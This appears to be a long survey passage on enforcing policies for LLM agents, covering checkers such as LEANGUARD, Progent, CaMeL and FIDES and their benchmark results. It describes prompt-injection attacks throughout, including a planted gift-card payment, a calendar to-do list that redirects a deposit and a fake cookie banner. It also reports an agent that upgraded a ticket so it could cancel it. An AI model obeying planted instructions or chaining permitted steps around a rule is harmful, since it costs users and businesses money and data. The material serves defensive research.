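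*PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a less rigid method. A separate verifier keeps a graph of the required steps, tracks each of the customer's requests on it and prompts the agent when a step is due. In the paper's tests, the share of tasks that agents passed in all four attempts rose by an average of 20 percentage points.

### Violations with and without the checks

In their third study, Hong and colleagues ran agents with and without the checks. They used GPT-4o and GPT-5 on a cleaned-up version of the airline tasks, and only GPT-5 on the other two benchmarks. The agents always had the full policy in their prompts, even when the tools did not enforce it.

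To count violations in the runs without enforcement, the researchers had the same checks record forbidden calls without blocking them. When a check needed an argument that the original tool lacked, such as the customer's ID, the program paused the agent and prompted the model to repeat the call with it. The program then continued from the original call so that the measurement would not affect the agent's behaviour. If the model couldn't supply the argument, the run counted as a violation.

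The original medical benchmark lets the agent write its own web requests to the records system. The team also built a version with eight fixed tools and added the checks to that version. In another 50 medical tasks, simulated users tried to manipulate the agent into breaking a rule.

| Test | Model | Runs with a violation, no checks | Success, no checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
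| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, 100 tasks | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical, fixed tools, 300 tasks | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical, own requests, 300 tasks | GPT-5 | 39% | 64% | 67% (fixed tools) |
| Medical, manipulative users, fixed tools | GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |
| Medical, manipulative users, own requests | GPT-5 | 78% | not measured | not measured |

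With the checks on, the violation rate was zero in every test. The same code defined and blocked violations, so the zeros are not evidence that the researchers translated the rules correctly. CAR-bench's own policy score, based partly on a language model's judgement, rose from 83% to 97%, which gives some independent support.

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of airline runs with a violation from 52% to 20%. Another 10% of GPT-5's runs were unclear, because the model did not reproduce the call that the check needed. This is still a large improvement, and today's models may do better. But a model's violation rate can be very different on another set of requests. With the same medical tools, GPT-5 broke a rule in 23% of ordinary tasks and in 62% of tasks with manipulative users.

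A customer whom the agent turns away can start a new conversation and ask again. If the model refuses a forbidden cancellation 99% of the time and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting the refund. The check in the cancellation tool uses the reservation data, so if the flight has departed, every attempt fails. A better model makes each violation less likely, but a correct check that can't be bypassed prevents the action altogether.

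### Whether checks make agents less useful

Hong and colleagues report that success rates rose with guardrails in all their comparisons, which addresses the worry that guardrails will stop an agent from doing legitimate work. After reading the transcripts, they suggest that a refused call helps because the agent learns from the error message which rule it broke. It can then look for a permitted alternative instead of finishing the task wrongly.

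The gains on the car tasks and over the fixed medical tools were statistically significant, but those on the airline tasks were not. GPT-5's gain there was one extra task out of 50. With so few tasks, the test could also have missed a modest loss.

τ²-bench also counts a forbidden change to the database as a failed task, so blocking one can turn a failure directly into a success. OpenRouter points out that when the right response is to refuse, an agent that ignored every request would pass too. The success rate therefore partly measures rule-following a second time. In the tests by Reddy and colleagues, most of GPT-4o mini's gain came from the 26 tasks in which a check refused at least one call. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change on the other 24 could be due to chance.

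Badly designed checks do make agents less useful. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, tested two ways of checking the airline agent's changes to bookings. ToolGuard, an earlier system, uses Python checks that a language model writes in advance and that examine only the tool call. In the team's own system, PolicyGuard, a language model reads the whole conversation before each change and allows or blocks it. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent passed in all of four attempts:

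| Agent | No checks | ToolGuard (code) | PolicyGuard (model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

With ToolGuard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled all 24 forbidden requests correctly in every attempt. But on the 26 tasks that required a change, its score fell from 50% to 19% because ToolGuard's code blocked legitimate changes. Kang and colleagues argue that code can't enforce the airline's requirements well because about two thirds of them concern the conversation, such as whether the customer agreed to a booking.

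That seems to contradict the finding that code could enforce 82% of the airline's requirements. The two teams counted different lists of requirements and also gave the code different capabilities. ToolGuard has to check a tool call without any information about whether the customer consented. Hong and colleagues changed the surrounding program so that it asks for consent itself and records the answer, which code can then check.

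ToolGuard's results also depend on how well a model translated the policy into code. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model compiled the airline policy into 16 rules, which gave the right verdict on 32 of 33 handwritten tests. That is a good score for an automatic translation, but an airline would want to find the remaining error before using the rules with customers.

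With PolicyGuard, all three agents handled every forbidden request correctly in all four attempts. This was better than the result with code for two of the three agents, but it doesn't prove that PolicyGuard never fails. A checker that failed 3% of the time would still get through 96 independent attempts without a failure about 5% of the time. PolicyGuard also adds a model call to every change. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a competing system that uses code, found that its own reimplementation of PolicyGuard made simulated conversations take 74% longer on average. An airline could use code to check dates, cabins and amounts, and use a model only for questions such as whether the customer asked for compensation.

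The share of a company's policy that code could enforce is uncertain, because the 74% comes from only three policies. For the medical policy, GPT-5.2 wrote 50 requirements. GPT-5 then proposed 5,138 more in an automated hazard analysis, and the researchers reduced these to 38 by sampling, merging and splitting them. No doctor or hospital reviewed the result. The medical requirements lowered the overall figure, since code could enforce 86% of the requirements in the other two policies (59 of 69). A real hospital's rules could be easier or harder to code.

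The researchers also judged for themselves which rules were enforceable. They did not write checks for ten of the 34 medical rules they judged enforceable, because the checks required medical knowledge, such as which dosage units are right for each drug. An expert could probably list such facts, but the list would need updating as drugs and guidelines change.

### Upgrading a ticket in order to cancel it

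An agent can also get around a rule by taking a series of permitted steps. In a run from *Soteria* (2026), a customer asked GPT-5.4 mini to cancel two reservations. One did not qualify, so the agent upgraded it to business class and then cancelled both. The cancellation tool shown earlier would have allowed this, because by then the database listed the ticket as business class.

*Soteria* counts the upgrade as a violation, but the airline's policy doesn't clearly forbid it. The policy allows customers to change cabin on any reservation with no flown flights and to cancel any business-class ticket. It doesn't mention upgrading a ticket to cancel it. The benchmark gave the run full credit, which required its final database to match the reference solution's. This suggests the reference solution also upgraded the ticket. In another task, the reference solution upgrades a basic economy ticket,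 whose flights can't be changed, and then changes the flights.

The workaround could be expensive for a real airline, because the customer gets a refund for a ticket sold as non-refundable. Even a mathematical proof that the tool follows the written rules would not reveal the problem. If the airline decides to forbid the workaround, the developer can make the tool check which cabin class the customer originally booked, provided that the database still has it.

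## A checker with a proof: LEANGUARD

An airline that puts its cancellation rules into code still has to trust that the code is correct. Developers can test it on a few dozen cases, but an agent may send a combination of arguments and records that nobody tested. A mathematical proof can cover every combination. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks each tool call against a formal policy and comes with a proof that its decisions follow that policy.

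The checker is written in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. A programmer can write a function in Lean, state a theorem about it and give a proof, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every step of the proof. For a refund function, the theorem might be that it refuses every amount above $50. Tests could try $51 and $500, but the proof covers all amounts. Leonardo de Moura started the Lean project at Microsoft Research in 2013 and wanted to keep the part that people have to trust small.

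### One exchange through the checker

In the paper's main example, a customer wants to exchange an item from an online shop. A tool result contains an injected instruction to settle the price difference with a certain gift card and not to ask the customer. The card belongs to an attacker. Without LEANGUARD, the agent obeys. With it, the exchange proceeds as follows:

1. The model proposes the exchange as an ordinary tool call. The surrounding program intercepts the call and treats everything in it as untrusted.
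2. An *adapter*, which is code written for this shop, takes a snapshot of the shop's database and looks up the facts the policy needs, such as who owns the order. Text in tool results never counts as a fact, so the injected note can't establish that the customer agreed.
3. LEANGUARD evaluates the policy on the call, the facts and a log of earlier events. Two rules fail, because the customer has not confirmed the exchange and the gift card is not on the account.
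4. LEANGUARD refuses the call and returns the names of the failed rules, with a hint to ask the customer for confirmation.
5. The agent asks, the customer confirms on a separate screen, and the model proposes a corrected exchange. LEANGUARD allows it, logs it and only then runs the tool.

Each confirmation authorises one action with its exact arguments and can be used only once. A customer who agrees to pay a $10 difference for an exchange has not authorised a $100 payment or a second exchange.

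Logging the call before the tool runs also helps prevent double payments. Suppose the shop's agent sends a $40 refund and the payment service never replies. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice. LEANGUARD blocks the second attempt because it counts the refund as used from the moment it sends the first call. But if the first payment failed, the customer has to wait until someone finds out.

### Permits, requirements and past events

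A LEANGUARD policy contains three kinds of rule. A *permit* places an action in a class the agent may perform, and LEANGUARD refuses any action without one. A *requirement* is a further condition that must hold whenever it applies, such as the customer's confirmation. A *forbid* blocks an action outright. A broad permit can't override an unmet requirement or a forbid, so a developer can add a restriction without rereading every permit.

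Many rules depend on what happened earlier in the conversation, and LEANGUARD has three operators for them:

| Operator | True when | Example for a shop |
|---|---|---|
| PREVIOUS | The condition held at the preceding relevant event | The agent's last action on this order was to read it |
| ONCE | A matching event happened earlier | The customer has logged in |
| SINCE | The condition has held ever since an earlier event | The order has stayed the same since the customer confirmed |

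To evaluate the last example, LEANGUARD reads the log backwards from the newest event. If it finds the confirmation before any change to the order, the condition holds. If the agent swapped an item after the confirmation, LEANGUARD finds that change first and the condition fails. A developer can limit each operator to a period of time, or to events about the same customer or order. Without the second kind of limit, "the agent has read the order" might be true because the agent read a different order.

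LEANGUARD treats missing or malformed data as an error, and refuses the call if any relevant rule produces one. Suppose a shop may refund an order only if it has not already done so, and the refund record fails to load. A carelessly written program would treat the missing record as "no refund" and issue the refund. The airline checks that Reddy and colleagues built, by contrast with LEANGUARD, let a call through when a check crashed.

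### What the theorem covers

With permits P₁, P₂ and so on, requirements R₁, R₂ and so on, and forbids F₁, F₂ and so on, LEANGUARD's decision is

allow ⇔ (P₁ or P₂ or …) and (R₁ and R₂ and …) and not (F₁ or F₂ or …) and no errors

A program meant to compute this could still contain a bug, such as a version of ONCE that looks only at the latest event. To rule out such bugs, the researchers gave the policy language a second definition, separate from the program, and proved that the two agree. The second definition uses *linear temporal logic*, a standard notation for statements about sequences of events. *LeanLTL* (Vin and Miller, 2025) had already introduced a Lean library for this logic.

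In that logic, "finally p" means that p is true at some later step. LEANGUARD's log runs from newest to oldest, so a later step in the log happened earlier, and "finally" becomes ONCE. Likewise, "until" becomes SINCE and "next" becomes PREVIOUS.

Let c stand for the proposed call together with the facts and the log, and let D(P, c) be the program's decision under policy P. The soundness theorem is that, for every P and every c,

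D(P, c) = allow ⇒ c satisfies P

where "satisfies" has the meaning from temporal logic. The researchers also proved the converse, so the program never refuses a call that the formal policy allows. Lean checks these proofs once, when a developer builds the policy. During a conversation, LEANGUARD only runs the compiled program.

It follows that the agent can't cause a change the policy forbids, on three conditions.

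First, the facts must be accurate. The theorem doesn't cover the adapter, and LEANGUARD stopped 72 calls in testing because the adapter handled prices incorrectly. Those errors led to refusals, but an adapter that reported the wrong owner for an order could let a forbidden exchange through. The theorem also doesn't cover how a conversation becomes a record of consent. In the experiments, a language model took the place of the confirmation screen, so one of the "trusted" facts came from a probabilistic source.

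Second, every call that matters must pass through LEANGUARD. Another route to the payment system would let calls bypass it, like the forgotten store-credit tool in the shop.

The third condition is that the written policy is the right one. Lean can establish that a statement is proved, but not "whether it is the intended statement", according to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*. The theorem would still hold if a $50 limit were written with cents and dollars mixed up. For the tests, a language model drafted the policies from the benchmark's text and people corrected them. The resulting 45 rules take up 583 lines, which is short enough for a person to review.

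*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes similar Lean checks for financial agents and names the translation into Lean as the main vulnerability. One of its sample rules forbids trades above 10% of a firm's available daily capital. If the model translates this as a limit on each trade, an agent could spend most of the capital in a series of smaller trades. Lean would approve every trade, and only someone who knew what the firm meant could tell whether the translation was wrong.

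*Trust*, a guide to what Lean users depend on, explains that anyone who runs a compiled Lean program also relies on the compiler, the operating system and the hardware. *who watches the watchers* describes a 156-byte ZIP file that could overflow a memory buffer in Lean's own runtime code, which no proof about the ZIP program covered. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) announced a fix for a kernel bug that let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted. For a shop, though, a mistake in the policy or the adapter is much more likely to cause a wrong refund.

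### No forbidden calls, but some flagged conversations

Sankar and colleagues tested five open Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench. Each model attempted each task once without LEANGUARD, once with refusals alone, and once with *feedback*, where each refusal included the failed rules and a hint.

| | No checker | Bare refusal | With feedback |
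|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that took effect | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Task success | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Conversations flagged by a model judge | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The 33 calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 conversations, or 2.0%. The researchers found them by replaying the logs through the policy. A replay can't show whether a customer would have confirmed an action, so the true number may be higher. Hundreds of other calls broke a rule but changed nothing.

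The same policy both defined the violations and blocked them, as in the tests by Hong and colleagues, so finding zero violations confirms only that the program worked as the theorem predicts.

The drop in task success with bare refusals was statistically significant, but the smaller drop with feedback was not. The feedback result averages a 7.9-point fall in retail with a rise of about 2.5 points in the other two areas. When the researchers ran one model four times on the benchmark's official test split of 100 tasks, its retail success fell by 11.9 points. Part of the loss may come from two rules that were stricter than the benchmark's policy, which together stopped 164 calls, mostly repeated changes to a retail order.

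The judge was Qwen3.8-27B, the largest of the tested models. It read each conversation and looked for breaches of the benchmark's full policy in ordinary language. Under LEANGUARD it flagged 182 calls, all of which the formal policy allowed:

| Why the judge and LEANGUARD disagreed | Calls |
|---|---|
| LEANGUARD had a recorded confirmation, but the judge found no proper consent | 71 |
| LEANGUARD used facts from the records that the judge did not see | 37 |
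| The formal policy had no rule on the matter | 69 |
| The call only read data | 5 |

The judge was probably wrong in the second group. For example, it objected to 18 roaming activations even though the customer's phone was abroad, according to the records. The third group includes calls that handed a customer to a human too early. Some of those calls did break the benchmark's policy, but LEANGUARD could not refuse them because nobody had written a formal rule against them.

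The first group is harder to settle because one model produced the confirmations and another disputed them. At least some confirmations were faulty. One approval left out the limit the customer put on the payment. LEANGUARD then correctly applied its rule to a false record, so the top row of the results omits a violation that the customer suffered. A real confirmation screen would remove the model from this step.

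### Hostile instructions and a read-only agent

τ²-bench customers may ask for forbidden things, but they don't set out to attack the agent. To test that, the researchers used DTap, a collection of more than 50 simulated services modelled on products such as Gmail, PayPal and Slack. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, built 6,682 tasks on it, of which 3,876 are attacks. In a *direct* attack, the user is the attacker and asks the agent for something harmful. In an *indirect* attack, the user is honest and a third party uses prompt injection, for instance in a message or a tool description. A program then inspects the simulated service, for instance to see whether money has moved.

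Some of the attacks consist of steps that each look harmless. In one, a calendar note asks the agent to work through a to-do list. One item changes the user's emergency contact to the attacker, and another sends a deposit to the emergency contact. About a quarter of the attacks succeeded even against Claude Code, the most resistant agent that Chen and colleagues tested.

LEANGUARD's policies covered seven of DTap's 14 areas. The agent had permission to read public data and the customer's own records, but not to change anything.

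| | No checker | LEANGUARD with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

These rates exclude runs that received no score, often because the conversation had grown too long for the model. Such runs made up about 10% of those without LEANGUARD and 14% of those with it.

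Most of the protection came from withholding permission to write. A developer could have got much of it by removing the agent's write tools, with no proof at all. The results by area make this clear:

| Area | Legitimate tasks completed | Direct attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% → 29.0% | 72.4% → 7.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% → 0% | 64.3% → 0% |
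| Finance | 86.7% → 0% | 35.6% → 0% |
| Medical | 45.9% → 0.3% | 53.8% → 14.2% |

If an agent can't book flights, an attacker can't use it to book one, but neither can a customer. In telecom, the legitimate tasks rarely required a change, so the agent lost no usefulness. This is a good argument for giving an agent only the permissions its job needs, but it doesn't show that LEANGUARD can tell a legitimate booking from a malicious one, because LEANGUARD never had to make that distinction. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that the setup overstates the protection a working deployment would have.

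The overall completion rate for legitimate tasks is also lower than one would expect from a read-only agent. Of the 1,918 legitimate runs that succeeded only without LEANGUARD, about half were medical tasks in which it blocked the agent from registering the patient, so no later step could succeed. Excluding medical tasks, completion fell from 60.2% without LEANGUARD to 24.3% with it.

A fairer test would grant the permissions that the legitimate tasks require and then repeat the attacks. The confirmation screen should help against planted instructions, since an honest customer can decline a strange payment. It would do little against direct attacks, where the attacker confirms the payment, so the policy would depend on rules about ownership, amounts and recipients.

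All 289 attacks that succeeded under LEANGUARD did so without changing any record. In 158 of them LEANGUARD had allowed no tool calls, and in the rest it had allowed only calls that read data. The harm was in the text the agent wrote, which a checker on tool calls does not control. Examples include a false bill amount, a manipulated diagnosis and a request for passport details under a pretext.

### Repairing a refused call

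An agent whose call is refused often sends the same call again. In the τ²-bench tests, feedback cut the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. It also raised the share of refused actions that the agent later completed properly, but only from 5.5% to 9.1%. Many of the remaining refused actions were ones that the policy would never allow or that the agent had already carried out.

The researchers therefore tried having Lean correct the call without the model. For a refused call, a search program tries up to 32 edits in order of preference. It returns the first edit that counts as preserving the user's intent and that it can prove the policy allows. For example, if an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, the program can change a refused payment of 70 to one of 40, provided the task permits a smaller payment.

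They replayed 1,613 refusals and found 252 that a change of arguments might fix. The program repaired 88 of them (35%), taking a median of 2 milliseconds. Of the repairs, 64 redirected a refund to the original payment method and 18 charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate.

The proof shows that the policy allows the new call, but a developer decides in advance which edits preserve the user's intent. If the developer defines these edits carelessly, the program could change a $500 refund for the $40 kettle to a $50 one, just as the format mask did. A customer who asked for a refund to a gift card may also not want it on the original card, so the agent would have to ask.

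The agents never received these repairs, because the search ran after the conversations had ended. In 22 cases, an agent had later made the same correction itself, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. That suggests many of the repairs were sensible, although an agent that corrects itself may be handling the whole task better.

### Progent and AgentSpec

LEANGUARD needs someone to write and review a policy for each business. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model write a new policy for each task. The policy's rules allow or forbid a tool depending on the call's arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

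Suppose a user asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent Slack messages, so the model proposes to allow three more tools. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model narrows the rule to messages for that recipient. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which may trick the model into proposing a rule that allows the forwarding.

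A *solver*, a program that decides questions of logic, compares each proposed policy with the current one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

That is, the new policy must allow nothing that the old one blocked. Any other change needs approval, so an attacker can't widen the agent's permissions unnoticed. But the email's request for Slack and the planted request for forwarding both count as expansions, and whoever approves them has to tell them apart.

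On AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions, Progent cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on ordinary tasks. In that test, the program approved every expansion of the policy automatically, so the guarantee didn't contribute to the low rate, which came from the model writing good policies. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, the rate fell to 0%. Only 6% of updates needed approval, which may be few enough for people to read.

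*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a bank transfer triggers a rule that checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user. An action that matches no rule goes ahead, so forgetting a rule leaves some actions unchecked. In LEANGUARD and Progent, forgetting a permit instead blocks legitimate work, which users are likely to complain about.

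| | LEANGUARD | Progent | AgentSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the policy | A model drafts it, people correct it | Mostly a model, for each task | People or a model |
| An action that no rule covers | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| What the rules examine | Arguments, records and past events | Tool names and arguments | The action and the agent's state so far |
| What is proved | Decisions match the formal policy | Permissions grow only with approval | Nothing, only tested |

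With handwritten rules, AgentSpec stopped every hazardous action in tests with a simulated household robot, but the robot's success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Rules written by a model were cruder. One meant to prevent dangerous pouring banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant.

Sankar and colleagues also ran Progent on τ²-bench. With Progent, forbidden changes occurred in 2.6% of conversations, compared with 2.0% without any checker, a difference that could be due to chance. Task success was 66.9%. The comparison puts Progent at a disadvantage because LEANGUARD's own policy defined what was forbidden. Progent's rules also can't look up whether a parcel has arrived. Its designers assumed an honest user and documents containing malicious instructions, but these tasks contain no planted instructions.

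*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that it doesn't address attacks on the agent's text output. Shi and colleagues note that Progent also can't stop attacks that use only the calls a task requires. For example, if a user asks an agent to buy a kettle, a planted product review can steer it towards the attacker's kettle, and the policy allows the purchase.

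## Separating trusted commands from untrusted data: CaMeL

Progent and LEANGUARD check what a tool call would do, but they don't follow data from one step to the next. If an agent is about to email a contract, the recipient's address may have come from the user or from a stranger's message, and the tool call is the same either way. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, describes CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), a system that records where such data came from.

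### Why prompt injection persists

Web developers have long had a similar problem with SQL, the language of database queries. If a website inserts a visitor's text directly into a query, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database run it as a command. Developers prevent this *SQL injection* with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database never runs the text.

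In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns developers not to expect a fix for prompt injection like the one for SQL injection. In his example, a recruiter's program asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. A database processes commands and data differently, but a language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and no setting would make it treat part of that text purely as data.

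Developers can train a model to prioritise their instructions, mark untrusted passages or filter out suspicious ones. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but an attacker can reword an attack and try again. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable and calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to use ordinary code to limit what the model can do, and to reconsider using a model if they can't tolerate the remaining risk. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a researcher from the software-security organisation OWASP still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026.

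### Sending Bob a document

CaMeL is based on the assumption that a model may obey instructions planted in text it reads, so it keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. It builds on a two-model design that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The *planner* reads the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never sees untrusted text. The *quarantined model* reads untrusted text but can't call tools.

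Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through the paper's main example. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The user adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the name of the document. The planner might write this program, in a restricted form of the Python language:

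```python
notes = find_meeting_notes()
name = ask_quarantined_model("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

CaMeL then handles the request as follows:

1. The planner finishes the program before any tool opens the notes, so nothing in them can influence which steps it writes.
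2. An *interpreter*, ordinary code that runs the program line by line, fetches the notes and labels them with their source.
3. The quarantined model extracts the document's name and Bob's address. The interpreter labels both as derived from the notes.
4. The interpreter fetches the document and records who may read it.
5. Before it sends the email, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. If the policy doesn't accept the address, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user to approve it.

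If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. Willison's original design would then send the document there, because the attack doesn't require changing any of the planned steps. CaMeL's labels, called *capabilities*, let the policy reject an address that came from an untrusted file.

Untrusted text therefore can't add an action that the planner didn't write, and it can't make the system send data anywhere the policy forbids. The second guarantee holds only if the labels and the policy are right and the interpreter tracks the data correctly. If the policy leaves the decision to the user, the guarantee also depends on the user noticing a wrong address.

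CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted. The user of the shop's refund agent is the customer, so CaMeL wouldn't stop a customer who falsely claims that a manager promised $500. The shop would still need its check on the refund amount.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the benchmark Shi and colleagues also used to test Progent, has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel, banking and Slack. Its attacks are instructions hidden in the data that tools return. According to the CaMeL paper, CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark. Reruns by other teams support this claim for security but not for usefulness.

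In the tests for *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL solved only 29 of the 97 tasks without an attack. Progent and the paper's own system each solved 59, although at least 20 attacks succeeded against Progent. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's published code to run the test, which may have affected its score.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with two newer models. They tried each task three times, with the policy checks on and off:

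| CaMeL on banking tasks | GPT-5.2: solved | GPT-5.2: successful attacks | MiMo-v2.5: solved | MiMo-v2.5: successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy checks off | 67% | 1 of 240 | 71% | 4 of 382 |
| Policy checks on | 38% | 0 of 231 | 38% | 0 of 357 |

The attack figures exclude runs that did not finish. The success rates have margins of error above 20 percentage points because there were so few tasks.

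Few attacks succeeded even without the checks, because separating the two models stops many of them. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that the plan for the task wouldn't contain. For example, a plan for summarizing recent transactions wouldn't include a payment, so planted text can't cause one. The checks matter for the other 47 combinations, where the plan contains an action that the attacker could misuse. But they also block legitimate payments based on untrusted files, which helps explain why CaMeL solved about half as many tasks with the checks on as with them off.

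CaMeL also uses more tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as without a defence. Small models often fail to write a program that runs. Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, tested 15 open models, most of them small, and found that CaMeL's programs failed to run in up to 68% of attempts.

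### FIDES: labels for trust and for readers

Microsoft's FIDES also keeps untrusted text away from the main model, but that model chooses its actions one at a time instead of writing a complete program first. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues describe it as a form of *information-flow control*, a long-established method of labelling data and restricting where it can go. Each piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is trusted only if both were, and

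readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

so only people who could read both sources may read the result.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* shows how this can prevent a leak even when there is no attacker. Alex asks an agent to handle the unanswered emails in his inbox. One, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who isn't authorised to see the figures yet. Once the agent has read both emails, the only permitted readers of anything it writes are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't reply to Marco without Alex's approval. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the permitted readers would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out.

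FIDES stores untrusted text in variables and shows the main model only their names. The model can pass a variable to a tool or ask a quarantined model about it. It can also open the variable, but the conversation then becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions such as payments. Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an older model:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
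|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 152 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 0 |

The percentages are the share of tasks solved when there was no attack. The attack counts exclude cases that the researchers thought the benchmark had misjudged. Averaged over the four settings, FIDES with checks solved 50% of tasks, the ordinary agent with the same checks solved 42%, and the ordinary agent without protection solved 84%. Hiding data reduced performance less with a stronger model. With OpenAI's o1 and no checks, FIDES was only 6.3 points behind the ordinary agent.

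The zeros in the last column depend on how the researchers chose the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, so it has to decide which sources to trust.

Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), if a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats its results as trusted and public, which leaves a gap in the protection. Once untrusted text enters the context, the framework also treats the rest of the run as untrusted unless the developer removes that text.

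GitHub's MCP server can now attach such labels to its results, and GitHub's command-line coding agent has experimental support for them. The server labels content from public repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted. This is a reasonable default, but if an employee pastes a stranger's text into a private repository, the server will label it as trusted.

Chrome's browsing agent uses less of CaMeL's design. Google says CaMeL partly inspired its User Alignment Critic, a separate model that checks the agent's proposed actions. According to Google Cloud, the critic receives only metadata about each action and can veto it. This keeps planted text away from the critic, but the planning model still reads web pages. The critic is also a language model, so it can make mistakes and doesn't provide CaMeL's guarantee.

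### When the next step depends on the data

A planner can write the program for Bob's document in advance because the same steps work whatever the notes contain. Costa and colleagues call such a task *data-independent*. If S(d) is the set of action sequences that solve the task when the agent finds data d, the task is data-independent when at least one sequence belongs to every S(d):

S(d₁) ∩ S(d₂) ∩ S(d₃) ∩ … ≠ ∅

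A request to complete today's tasks from a to-do app is *data-dependent* because the planner can't choose the right tools without reading the list. One task might be to book a room and another to pay a bill. But if the planner reads the list, planted text can influence its choice. The researchers classify 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks as data-dependent, compared with 44% in banking and 43% in Slack.

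FIDES offers a compromise for simple cases. Suppose a user asks the agent to read three emails and add a meeting to the calendar if one of them requests it. The quarantined model reads the emails, and constrained decoding forces its answer to be true or false. The planner sees only that answer, which is too short to contain an instruction. If the answer is true, the quarantined model extracts the meeting's details and the planner passes them to the calendar without reading them. An attacker could still put a fake meeting in the calendar. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because most tasks didn't need it.

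CaMeL's planner can also write several branches in advance, and the data determines which one runs. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tried this with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner couldn't see the screen, so it had to prepare for cookie banners, login pages and failed clicks. Its plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo. On the OSWorld benchmark, the design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

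An attacker can also exploit the plan's branches by disguising an advertisement as a cookie banner. The model reading the screen then chooses the branch for closing banners, and the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website while still following the plan. A policy can't easily prevent this, because a click could close a banner, delete a file or open a malicious page, depending on what is on the screen.

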